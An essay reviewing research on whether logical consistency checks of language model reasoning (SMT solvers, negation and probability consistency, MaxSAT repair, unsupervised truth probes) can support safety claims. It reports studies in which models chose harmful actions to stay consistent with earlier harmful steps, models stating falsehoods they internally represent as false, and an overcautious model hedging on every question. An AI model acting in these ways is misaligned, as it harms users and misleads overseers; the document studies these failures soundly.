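# Can the Logical Consistency of AI Reasoning Support Safety Claims?

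## Consistency, validity, truth and safety

Logical checks on AI systems test whether what a language model writes fits together logically. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. People now put questions to these programs in medicine, law, finance and public administration, where a wrong answer can harm someone's health or lose them money. The models' mistakes read as smoothly as everything else they write, and it is still hard to find out from a model's inner workings why it gave an answer. Researchers and companies have therefore built tools that check the text itself. Some compare a model's answers with one another, and others translate its written argument into symbols and have a second program check the steps.

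Basing a safety claim on a good result from such a tool requires several further assumptions, because the result describes the text, while the claim concerns what happens to the patient, the claimant or the account holder. These assumptions are easy to miss because "consistent", "valid", "sound", "correct" and "safe" all sound like praise for the same thing.

### Five properties that come apart

A set of statements is logically consistent if all of them could be true together. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a question-answering model, Macaw, that failed this test: it answered yes to whether a magpie is a bird, yes to whether a bird has wings, and no to whether a magpie has wings. At least one of these answers must be false because they contradict each other. But consistent answers can also be false. If Macaw had also denied that a magpie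 is a bird, its three answers would have been consistent, but two would have been wrong. Similarly, a dosing assistant that recommends the same tenfold overdose however a nurse phrases the question is consistent but unsafe.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and so all toasters are time-travel devices. That argument is valid, and so is "antibiotics cure influenza, this patient has influenza, so an antibiotic will cure this patient". But a doctor who acted on the second argument would be making a mistake, because antibiotics don't cure influenza.

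An invalid argument can also reach a true conclusion. Consider the argument "All popes live in the Vatican; John Paul II lives in the Vatican; therefore John Paul II is a pope." When he was alive, every line was true, but the argument was still invalid because many people who live in the Vatican are not popes. Language models often reach correct answers through invalid reasoning. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a benchmark on which invalid reasoning with a correct answer reached 51.8% on olympiad-level mathematics problems.

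A sound argument is a valid argument with true premises. Its conclusion must therefore be true, which makes soundness the strongest of the three properties. (Vendors of checking tools also use "soundness" for something else, a measured error rate.) A decision based on a true conclusion can still be bad, usually because it depends on facts the conclusion doesn't cover. Suppose a leaflet gives 500 mg as the usual dose for every adult, and a patient is an adult who is allergic to the drug. It follows that 500 mg is the leaflet's usual dose for this patient, but giving it would be unsafe because of the allergy.

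Decision correctness means that the decision was right by the facts and standards of the field, regardless of the argument given for it. Safe behaviour means that the harm resulting from a system's use stays acceptably rare and small across all the cases it handles. One correct dose is weak evidence of safety, because the system could have chosen it by chance. A system that sometimes proposes a wrong dose may still be safe enough if a pharmacist reliably catches the errors.

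### How a program checks an argument

The reasoning being assessed is usually a chain of thought, also called a trace, which is the step-by-step text that a model writes before or with its answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a function that takes a prompt and its context and returns this text and the answer. Users at first got the text by adding "Let's think step by step" to a question, but newer reasoning models write it without being asked. Trace validity is whether the written steps form a correct derivation of the answer, while faithfulness is whether they reflect what actually led the model to that answer. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that many authors instead use "faithfulness" for a step's agreement with the question and the earlier steps, which is a property of the text alone.

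A program can check ordinary prose only after the prose has been translated into formulas. Doing this translation automatically is called autoformalization, and a language model now typically does it. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, work with safety requirements for medical devices. One requires an alarm if a bolus (a single large dose of fluid) is active and the infused volume exceeds 400 mL. Its translation is an implication, with "bolus active and volume > 400" on the left and "alarm active" on the right. A translation can fail by omitting facts that a human reader would take for granted. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and the fact that Harry read *Walden*. Asked whether Harry gained knowledge, the checking program returns "uncertain" because the translation left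 out that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book.

The checking program is often an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. Its core procedure takes a formula built with "and", "or" and "not" and searches for a way to assign true or false to the parts that makes the whole formula true. If one exists, the formula is satisfiable. An SMT solver combines this search with reasoning about a subject such as arithmetic. The introductory article *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* illustrates this with the formula "*a* is not at least 3, and *a* is either at least 3 or at least 5". The solver first replaces "*a* is at least 3" with *p* and "*a* is at least 5" with *q*. The search then finds that the formula is true if *p* is false and *q* is true. The arithmetic procedure rules this out, because any number that is at least 5 is also at least 3, and adds that fact to the formula. The next search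 finds no assignment that works, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

This gives a test for entailment, the relation that holds when a conclusion must be true if the premises are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* describes one standard account of validity as the absence of a counterexample, meaning a circumstance in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. A solver can hunt for exactly that. The user gives it the premises and the *negated* conclusion:

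P₁ ∧ P₂ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ ∧ ¬C

If the premises and the negation of C cannot all be true together, no counterexample exists and the premises entail C. If they can, the solver returns a counterexample, a set of values that makes them all true. Microsoft's *Propositional Logic*, a page in the guide to the solver Z3, states the same principle for a single formula, which is valid precisely when its negation is unsatisfiable.

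If the premises contradict one another, the whole list is unsatisfiable whatever C is, so every conclusion passes the test, as does its negation. Hall and Eiers therefore include a separate query to check whether the requirements can all be true together.

### An invented dosing case

The following case is invented, and its numbers are not medical guidance. A model advises on the dose of a drug. It has two rules: a patient whose kidney function is below 30 mL/min gets half the dose, and any other patient gets the full dose. The patient's record gives a value of 45. The model writes that 45 is not below 30 and concludes "full dose". With *k* for kidney function, the solver receives:

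- *k* < 30 → half
- *k* ≥ 30 → full
- *k* = 45
- not full

The second and third lines together imply "full", and the last line is its negation. The list is therefore unsatisfiable, so the argument is valid.

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025), a method for checking chains of thought, distinguishes between statements that the premises entail, contradict or leave open. In this toy example, the three premises would leave the answer "half dose" open, because they don't rule out a patient getting both a half dose and a full one. A tool that looked only for contradictions would let this wrong answer through until someone added a premise that a patient can't get both.

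So add it, go back to the valid "full dose", and start breaking things.

Suppose the 45 is four months old and the patient's kidney function has since dropped to 22, so the right dose is now half what it was. The solver still uses 45, so its verdict does not change. *VeriFin* (2026), a framework for checking numerical claims in finance, addresses part of this problem by taking values from companies' official filings and doing the calculation independently of the claim being checked. This protects against figures the model made up, but less against figures that were correct when filed and are now out of date.

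The record may instead be current and the translation wrong. If "below 30" becomes "below 50", the formal rules prescribe half a dose at 45, the solver rejects the model's correct answer, and a system that has the model revise until the solver approves will end up under-dosing the patient. If it becomes "below 13", the solver correctly approves the full dose for this patient but will also approve it for the next patient, whose value is 20 and who should get half. Subtler errors matter only at the boundary, for a patient whose value is exactly 30. In an example from Hall and Eiers, a language model produced three translations of a permitted temperature range for dialysis fluid, and they disagreed about whether the end points, 33°C and 40°C, were allowed. Hall and Eiers propose sampling several translations of each requirement and having the solver search for a value on which they differ. This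 method flagged 12 of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine. It is a good way to find ambiguous wording, but it cannot find a misreading that all the samples share.

A third patient takes a second drug that slows the clearance of the first, so a full dose is too much. Neither rule covers this interaction. "Everyone else gets the full dose" may be an accurate report of the two rules, but as a statement about good treatment it is false for this patient, and the solver cannot detect that a rule is missing. Adding "patients on the second drug get half a dose" is not enough, because the rules then prescribe both doses for this patient. The premises contradict one another, and the entailment test has the problem described above. Someone also has to rewrite the old rule to include the exception.

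The next failure cannot be seen in the text. Perhaps the model settled on "full dose" because most prescriptions in its training data were for full doses, and wrote the kidney argument afterwards. For a patient at 45, the dose and the argument are both correct, but the argument then gives no reason to expect the model to answer "half dose" at 22. This may matter little if a checker examines every case and blocks any order that does not match an approved conclusion, but it matters a great deal if a hospital reads fifty good arguments and decides to let the model run unsupervised.

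Finally, the order can be wrong even when nothing is wrong with the argument. The text may conclude "full dose" while the software sends the pharmacy an order for a double dose, or for the full dose under another patient's name. The solver checks only the text, so it would not detect either error.

### The links

Turned around, these failures give a list of what has to hold before "the reasoning is in order" supports "the decision is safe".

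1. The formulas mean what the rules and the written argument mean.
2. The solver's verdict on the formulas is right, and the premises do not contradict one another.
3. The premises are true of this case, now.
4. The rules cover everything that bears on the decision.
5. The written argument led to the answer, or some other mechanism forces the two to agree.
6. The action that follows is the one the argument recommends, and its effects in the actual setting are acceptable.

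Formal logic can establish validity, but none of the five failures, as first described, came from invalid reasoning. Comparing a model's answers with one another is a different kind of check and doesn't require formal logic. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Whether agreement is evidence of anything depends on how models make mistakes, which is an empirical question.

Some tools are designed to cover only part of the list. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) treats verifying a decision and verifying its explanation as separate tasks. This separation makes sense because an office can grant the right benefit but send a letter that gives the wrong grounds.

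### Who claims what

The most confident case for logical checks comes from regulated industries. Many firms have a second language model grade the answers of the first. HKU SPACE's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, which presents Amazon's case for its own checking product, argues that using one probabilistic system to validate another cannot give regulators the auditable guarantee they want, whereas a check grounded in mathematical logic can. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) adds that in fields such as drug manufacturing, a violation detected after the event is already a regulatory finding, so formal rules should shape what the system does as well as monitor it.

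Others make the more modest claim that consistency is a precondition of trust. Cheng and colleagues call logically consistent models essential to trustworthy systems, and Feng and colleagues hold that an invalid step damages trust even when the final answer is right. This claim is hard to dispute, since nobody should rely on a source that affirms and denies the same thing. But Cheng and colleagues go further and write that consistent models can be verified for correctness directly, without complicated benchmarks. That works only because their definition of consistency also forbids contradicting a knowledge base, so the assurance of truth comes from the knowledge base. The structured, coherent style of reasoning models may even do harm. Wang and colleagues warn that it makes false content more credible and harder for users to spot, and they list healthcare and law among the fields at risk.

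The people who build these checkers are often the most explicit that much of the risk lies in the premises and the specification (the formal statement of what a system must or must not do). Hall and Eiers write that verification can succeed while checking the wrong specification entirely. *VeriFin* makes the related point that a solver's inference is deterministic only relative to the formulas it receives, so an error in translation can still produce a wrong conclusion. The solver therefore guarantees only the step from formulas to verdict. Feng and colleagues note that their method might list "the sky is purple" among the premises an argument needs, and the logic would not rule it out. As a safeguard, they have a language model judge whether each premise is acceptable. This probably helps, but it relies on one probabilistic system to validate another, which, by Amazon's argument, cannot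 provide guarantees.

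## What agreement among a model's answers shows about their truth

The simplest logical check compares a model's answers and ignores its written argument. A tester asks several related questions and sees whether the answers could all be true together. The tester doesn't have to translate anything into formulas or know the right answers, so the method is attractive for questions that experts can't settle or that only future events will settle. Agreement doesn't prove truth (the dosing assistant's answers agreed on an overdose), but it might still be evidence, and it is possible to work out how strong that evidence is.

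### Four kinds of consistency

Negation consistency means that a model affirms exactly one of a statement and its negation:

p ⊕ ¬p

The symbol ⊕ means "one or the other but not both". Cheng and colleagues cite a failure by the model Llama-2 70B, which answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not.

Implication consistency concerns a rule, p → q ("if p, then q"). A model that accepts the rule and affirms p must also affirm q:

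p → q, p ⊨ q

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". For example, "this sample is iron" ⊨ "this sample is metal", because all iron is metal. A model that calls a sample iron but denies that it is metal therefore contradicts itself.

Transitivity consistency chains two rules together:

p → q, q → r ⊨ p → r

If a tsunami makes wood moister, and moister wood weathers more, then a tsunami leads to more weathering. The computation needed to check a model's answers for this kind of consistency grows quickly, because the number of triples grows with the cube of the number of statements. A thousand statements give about a billion ordered triples.

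Many answers are probabilities, and these have to obey the rules of probability:

- P(A) + P(not A) = 1
- P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B
- P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) illustrates the middle rule with football. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. For the last rule, suppose a forecaster gives a drug a 40% chance of approval this year and, if it is approved, a 50% chance of reaching pharmacies by summer. The forecaster must then give a 20% chance to both happening.

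### How often recent models contradict themselves

In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) tested how consistently models answer a question when its wording changes but its logic doesn't. They built 350 question families, 50 in each of seven categories. Each family has a base question and four reformulations. One common reformulation is the contrapositive, which turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". Others add a double negation, negate the question so that the right answer flips, or, as a control, put the question in the passive voice. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined".

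When Gu and Chen tested models in April 2026, putting a question in the passive voice had little effect on accuracy. The models got both the base question and its passive version right in 94% to 99.7% of cases. Logical rewording caused more errors. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but it got both the base question and its contrapositive right only 72.4% of the time. Telling it to think step by step barely changed its results.

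The larger GPT-5.4 did better overall, though unevenly. This table shows the share of families in which it got all five questions right, first without extended reasoning and then with reasoning set to high.

| Category | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |
| Propositional logic | 86% | 100% |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 92% | 20% |
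| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
| Multi-step inference | 100% | 100% |
| De Morgan's laws ("and" and "or" under negation) | 100% | 100% |
| All families | 86.6% | 86.6% |

Reasoning fixed most of the problems with nested negation but made the answers about quantifiers much worse, so the total did not change. With 50 families in a category, a figure of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, but a fall from 92% to 20% is far too large to be due to chance. The nested negations are also artificial, since few people ask whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals.

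Gu and Chen call the share of families with five right answers "family consistency". This measures accuracy, since a model that gave five matching wrong answers would fail it. But their figures put bounds on how many families contain contradictions. GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of base questions right and 60.3% of whole families, so in 38.6% of families it contradicted a correct base answer by getting at least one reformulation wrong. By the same subtraction, GPT-5.4 contradicted itself in at least 12.3% of families without reasoning and at least 6.3% with it. With reasoning, it got the base question wrong in another 7.1% of families, where its other four answers may or may not have agreed with the wrong one.

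Other models fail more crudely, by favouring one answer whatever the logic. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models, most of them with openly available weights, on 14,320 questions about what follows from sentences with "probably", "might" and "must". Each model's score was the lower of two accuracies, one on questions where "yes" was right and one on questions where "no" was right. Only 9 models beat chance, and most of the rest favoured one answer in this way. Accuracy also differed by up to 64 percentage points between questions with the same meaning, depending on whether the negation was a prefix ("incorrect") or a separate word ("not correct").

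### What contradictions reveal about the error rate

Suppose a tester asks a model two yes/no questions, whether p is true and whether not-p is true, and each has a definite right answer. If the model says yes to both or no to both, exactly one of its answers is wrong. If it says yes to one and no to the other, its answers are either both right or both wrong.

Let v be the share of pairs on which the model contradicts itself. Let w be the share of the *consistent* pairs on which both answers are wrong. The error rate over all answers is then:

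e = v/2 + (1 − v)w

The last term can't be negative, so e is at least v/2. A model that contradicts itself on 30% of pairs therefore gets at least 15% of its answers wrong, and the tester can work this out without knowing any of the right answers.

But when v is zero, e equals w, and w can be anything between 0 and 1. A model that never contradicts itself may be right about everything or wrong about everything, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

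When a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to a question and its negation, exactly one of the two answers is right. A model that says yes to everything contradicts itself on every such pair, and exactly half its answers are wrong. Consistency checks are good at exposing the kind of bias that Hasan and colleagues found, because a model with a fixed "yes" or "no" gives the same answer when the question is negated.

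The minimum error rate implied by contradictions falls as the groups of questions get larger. If a share v of groups contain a contradiction, each group has k questions, and a contradiction shows only that at least one answer is wrong, the error rate is at least v/k. More than one answer in a group may be wrong. For example, a model that calls a sample iron but denies that it is metal has made one mistake if the sample is iron, and two if it is copper.

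In Gu and Chen's results, GPT-5.4-mini contradicted itself in at least 38.6% of families of five, so at least 7.7% of its answers were wrong. Adding up its failures on each type of question gives a true error rate of at most about 9.5%. The 7.7% floor is close to the true rate because GPT-5.4-mini rarely got a whole family wrong. This is expected for easy questions with tricky wording, but it is little evidence about hard questions with plain wording.

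A program can always remove the contradictions by flipping one answer in each contradictory pair. Suppose it picks the true side with probability q. Then both answers in the pair become right with probability q and wrong with probability 1 − q, and the error rate falls by:

v(q − ½)

If q is below one half, the "fall" is negative and the repair makes things worse.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 answers, with v at 20% and w at 10%. The 200 contradictory pairs each contain one wrong answer. Of the 800 consistent pairs, 80 are wrong on both sides, which adds 160 wrong answers and brings the total to 360, an error rate of 18%. If the repair picks the true side in 70% of the contradictory pairs, the other 60 become wrong on both sides, and the total drops to 280, or 14%. If it picks the true side in only 40%, 120 pairs become wrong on both sides, and the total rises to 400, or 20%.

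In both cases the repair removes every contradiction, so someone who sees only the repaired answers cannot tell whether it helped. Even a perfect repair, with q at 100%, would not correct the 160 wrong answers in pairs that were already consistent, because the program only looks for contradictions.

### Repair in practice

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) describes an early repair system built around Macaw, the question-answering model from the magpie example. The system stores Macaw's answers and corrects them with a weighted MaxSAT solver. Each answer and rule has a weight, and when they can't all be true together, the solver looks for the assignment of true and false values that minimizes the total weight of those violated.

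Kassner and colleagues give the answer "a poodle is a dog" a weight of 0.9, based on the model's confidence, and the rule "if it is a dog, it has a tail" a weight of 0.8. Suppose the model also answered, with a confidence of 0.3 (a number invented for this example), that a poodle has no tail. These three statements can't all be true, so the solver rejects the one with the lowest weight and concludes that a poodle has a tail.

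This repair raised consistency from 72.5% to 96.0% on 12,525 facts about 85 animals and plants. Consistency here is the share of applicable rules that the answers obey, and a rule applies only if the model has affirmed its "if" part. A model that said no to everything would break no such rule, so Kassner and colleagues added weaker rules in the reverse direction (a thing with a tail is a dog or a cat or something else on a list). Accuracy also improved, from 69.3 to 85.8 on F1, a score that falls when a model affirms falsehoods or misses truths.

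That is a large gain, and in the terms above it means the solver usually picked the true side. The unrepaired model recognised about 98% of the true facts, but only about 54% of what it affirmed was true. It would agree, for example, that a poodle is a bathroom. Rules about which categories exclude each other are well suited to correcting such errors. Besides consistency, the system also had a good deal of outside information about what is true to help it. Kassner and colleagues took the rules from existing databases, checked the "if it is a dog, it has a tail" kind by hand, and set the rules' weights by trying values on 1,072 facts whose answers they knew.

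The solver also made mistakes. The model correctly said that a rat is not a cat, but it also believed that rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules link these features to cats. Together, the weak rules outweighed the strong rule against a rat being a cat, and the solver changed the answer to "a rat is a cat". This is an example of q below one half, where several beliefs, some true and some false, support the same wrong answer and outweigh a correct belief.

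*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) replaced the hand-collected rules with a second language model that estimates whether one answer entails or contradicts another. A MaxSAT solver then chooses the best combination of answers. With this system, called ConCoRD, F1 rose from 0.831 to 0.914 for the smaller of two Macaw models and from 0.855 to 0.931 for the larger.

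Mitchell and colleagues also ran the repair with the official rules in place of the estimated ones. For the smaller model, this raised consistency from 0.920 to 0.934 but lowered accuracy, measured by F1, from 0.914 to 0.862. They suggest that discarding low-confidence relations may work better than following the rules strictly, which seems plausible because many of the rules are only roughly true. Someone who chose between the two versions by their consistency would have picked the less accurate one. ConCoRD, too, has settings that its developers tuned on questions with known answers, so neither system's results show how often a repair would resolve a contradiction correctly in a field with no answer key.

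### Checks where nobody has the answers

The case for consistency checks is strongest when nobody can check the answers directly. Fluri and colleagues start with chess, where Leela Chess Zero plays so far above human level that no human can reliably judge its evaluation of a position. But anyone can see that a position without pawns or castling is worth the same after the board is rotated or mirrored. They generated 200,000 such positions, rotated and mirrored them, and compared the evaluations, which run from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). The evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.25 in 0.6%. In one of the worst cases, rotating or mirroring the board changed the estimated chance of winning by 69%.

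A violation like this proves that at least one evaluation is wrong, though not which one. Finding no violations proves much less, because the result depends on how thoroughly the tester searched. Fluri and colleagues warn that "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs". Their search program, which bred positions to maximise the disagreement, found up to nine times more failures than random sampling had.

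They also tested forecasts by GPT-4, a 2023 model that newer ones have long since surpassed. The probabilities it gave for an event and its negation were seriously inconsistent in 10.9% of pairs. When they told it to write out the opposite question first and answer both together, the figure fell to 2.9%. But serious disagreements between its answers to paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule (which links the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A) stayed high, at 58.8% before the change and 68.6% after. Improving one kind of consistency had not made the model a more coherent forecaster. Cheng and colleagues make the same point about repair methods in general.

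Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked whether consistency can at least predict accuracy. They needed a common scale for different kinds of inconsistency and took it from betting. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can bet against both forecasts and profit whoever wins. The size of the guaranteed profit measures the inconsistency. For a statement and its negation, with forecasts *a* and *b*, it is:

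V = −2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

If *a* and *b* add up to 1, V is zero. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a V of about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss the right total by ten points but give about 0.06, because V weights an error more heavily near certainty.

One study ran ten kinds of consistency check on forecasters built from eight language models and compared the results with Brier scores, which measure the squared distance between a forecast and what happened. Averaged over all ten checks, inconsistency by the betting measure had a correlation of 0.62 with forecasting error on questions from prediction sites and 0.49 on questions made from news articles. For a check on conditional probabilities, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.71. For the simple negation check, they were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news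 questions the more consistent forecasters tended to be slightly worse.

The likely reason for the difference is that a check is less informative when a forecaster can pass it without considering the question. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several checks, including negation and paraphrase. It fails the conditional check, because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%. Going through their list shows that this forecaster passes seven of the ten checks. On the news questions, the three it fails are also the three with the highest correlations by the betting measure.

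It is harder to tell how much of the correlation comes from consistency itself. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, and they tested few forecasters. For comparison, they report the correlation between forecasting error and the error rate on a general knowledge test, which was 0.55 on one set and 0.38 on the other. So consistency provides some information that general ability doesn't, at least in this small group.

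The researchers then built a forecaster that asks a model logically related questions and returns the consistent set of probabilities nearest to its answers. It became more consistent on the checks they had targeted, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. This is probably the most important result for anyone who wants to rely on consistency scores. A score can be a fair sign of quality among models that nobody has tuned to pass the test, and stop being one as soon as somebody does. A developer who trains or filters a model for consistency can therefore no longer use that consistency as evidence of accuracy.

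### Whether consistency can pick out the truth

A more ambitious idea is to use consistency to find the truth. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) worried that a language model may write falsehoods even when it in some sense represents the truth internally, because its training rewards imitation or approval. Truth obeys logical rules such as negation, and they guessed that few other features inside a language model do. If they were right, a program could search the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading a text) for a feature that obeys these rules, without any labelled examples.

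Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two texts, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No". It subtracts the average activations of each group, to remove the trivial difference between the two words. A probe, here a simple formula applied to the activations, then gives each text a probability of being true: p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

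L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. With this term alone, the probe could score perfectly by giving 0.5 to everything. The other term prevents this because it equals 0.25 per question when both probabilities are 0.5, and reaches zero only when one of them is zero.

Across ten datasets, the probe's answers were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%. In one test, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe on its activations stayed above 82%. So the method does find something in the activations, and it is sometimes more reliable than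 what the model writes.

But the loss has no term for truth. A probe can get the best possible score by tracking any yes/no property of questions, such as whether most people would answer "yes". If it gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to every question with the property, and the reverse to every question without it, the probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero. There are 2ⁿ such labellings of *n* questions, and the truth is one of them. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) develops this objection into a proof that arbitrary features satisfy the method's consistency requirement.

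The probe can only use what the activations contain, so it can't fit a random labelling of a large set of questions if nothing in the model corresponds to it. This limit explains why the method can work at all, but it also makes the result depend on which feature is prominent inside the model. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and that the original method assumes the next most prominent one is knowledge, which it may not be. Popular opinion, or the opinion of someone mentioned in the prompt, could be just as prominent and would be just as consistent.

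A probe that labels every statement correctly has the same loss as one that labels every statement incorrectly, so the loss can't show which is right. Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling better matched the correct answers, and suggested that statements joined by "and" could identify the right one without those answers. This would work in principle. Suppose p is true and q is false, so "p and q" is false. The reversed probe labels p false but q and "p and q" true, which breaks the rule that "p and q" is true only when both p and q are.

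More logic of this kind would rule out more labellings, but logic can only narrow the 2ⁿ labellings down to those that describe some possible world. Narrowing them further requires facts about the actual world. For example, a world in which antibiotics cure influenza breaks no rule of negation, conjunction or implication, so logic alone cannot rule it out.

Results are more encouraging when probes are trained with labels. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on statements marked true or false, then tested them on the negations of those statements. The probes failed on all six topics on Llama-2-7B, a small model, but beat chance on all six on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the most capable model tested. Beating chance is a low bar, but the pattern suggests that stronger models represent truth in a way that holds up under negation. Here the labels defined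 what the probe should find, and consistency served as a test of whether it had found it, which is a more modest role that consistency can fill.

### Errors that a model repeats

The most important number is therefore w, the share of consistent pairs that are wrong on both sides, and a consistency check can't measure it. It is likely to be well above zero, because models learn popular misconceptions from human text, and rephrasing a question doesn't correct them.

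Gu and Chen's quantifier results show that a model's answers can agree and still be wrong. With reasoning on high, GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" 119 times in that category, and it was wrong every time. It gave this answer to 24 of the 50 base questions and to 38 of the 50 double negations. Since there are only 50 families, the model must have given the same wrong answer to both of these logically equivalent questions in at least 12 of them (24%). A tester who compared the two answers would have seen perfect agreement. "Cannot be determined" is also the right answer to a question's negation whenever it is the right answer to the question, so an overly cautious model can pass a negation check as easily as a knowledgeable one. A medical or legal assistant that hedged on every question would do well on such checks but would not help its users.

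When questions are chosen to elicit misconceptions, agreement among a model's answers may be almost no evidence that they are true. Paleka and colleagues report that Raj and others (2023) found little to no correlation between consistency across paraphrases and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat human falsehoods.

Asking the identical question several times is an even weaker test. Fluri and colleagues asked each question four times and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the serious disagreements they had seen between paraphrases. A tester who only repeated the question would have missed at least four in five of those disagreements, and these are only the errors that some check on the answers could have caught.

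To measure w, someone who knows the answers has to mark a random sample of the consistent pairs. If an expert marks 300 pairs and finds none with both answers wrong, w is probably below 1%, because if w were 1%, a sample of that size would contain no such pairs only about one time in twenty. The estimate applies only to questions like those in the sample, so a hospital that wants one for dosing advice has to sample dosing advice. This method can't measure w for forecasts or decisions that no expert can yet mark.

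## Whether more consistent models behave more safely

A model can do harm without saying anything false, for example by giving a stranger accurate instructions for making a poison or emailing a patient's records to an advertiser. Safety therefore depends on what a model does and helps others do, as well as on the accuracy of its answers. Consistency might improve a model's behavior even where it does little for accuracy, so its effect on behavior needs separate evidence.

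### How a consistent model can do harm

A health insurer's assistant might follow the rule "refuse every claim form that has a blank field". It would refuse a cancer patient's claim because she left out her middle name, and it would refuse anyone else's for the same reason. The argument would pass a solver's check, but the rule is bad. A harmful aim can also pass. "Sell as many painkillers as possible" contradicts nothing unless the model also accepts a conflicting statement, such as "never sell painkillers to someone who seems addicted".

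If the model accepts both, it contradicts itself, and a consistency check may be useful. But the model can resolve the contradiction either by no longer selling to people who seem addicted or by dropping the rule against such sales. Either change makes it consistent, so, as with repairing contradictory answers, the result depends on which change it makes.

*History Anchors* (2026) found that asking models to stay consistent with harmful earlier behaviour can make them act far less safely. Each of its 100 scenarios gave a model a history containing three harmful steps and a choice of four actions to take next. Four leading models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4) never chose an unsafe action under the original prompt, but they chose one 91% to 98% of the time when an added sentence asked them to stay consistent with the earlier behaviour. The experiment tested consistency of behaviour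 rather than of logic, and the result partly measures obedience because the added sentence was an instruction.

### Repeated mistakes and random ones

A standard split from statistics helps to show which failures greater consistency can remove. Suppose someone asks a model the same question many times. The model's bias is the distance between its average answer and the right one, and its variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. Together they make up the error:

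average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right dose is 100 mg. A model that always answers 130 mg has a bias of 30 mg, zero variance and a mean squared error of 900. A second model answers 70 mg half the time and 130 mg the other half. Its average answer is right, so it has zero bias, but its variance and mean squared error are both 900. Averaging many answers removes the second model's error but doesn't reduce the first's. Asking the same question twice also exposes the second model half the time, when its two answers differ, but never exposes the first.

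A developer could also make the second model consistent by fixing its random choices, so that it always repeats its first answer. It would then always answer 70 mg or always answer 130 mg. This would remove the variance but turn all of the error into bias, and asking again would no longer reveal it.

Combining answers can also make a model less safe, because removing random variation makes the model take its more common action even more often. Suppose a model has two possible actions and picks the harmful one in 40% of runs. If the developer runs it 101 times and takes the majority choice, that choice is harmful only about 2% of the time. But if the model picks the harmful action in 60% of runs, the majority choice is harmful about 98% of the time.

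So it matters which kind of error models make. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether very capable systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal, which is bias, or by doing things that serve no goal at all, which is variance. Their main measure adds up both kinds of error over a set of questions and takes the share that is variance:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

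The measure is 0 if a model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes come entirely from variation between runs. Its name can be misleading, because a model that contradicts itself in exactly the same way on every run also scores 0.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about how an AI system should behave in risky situations. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions they used a probability-based version of the split, and for software repairs they recorded which tests each attempt passed.

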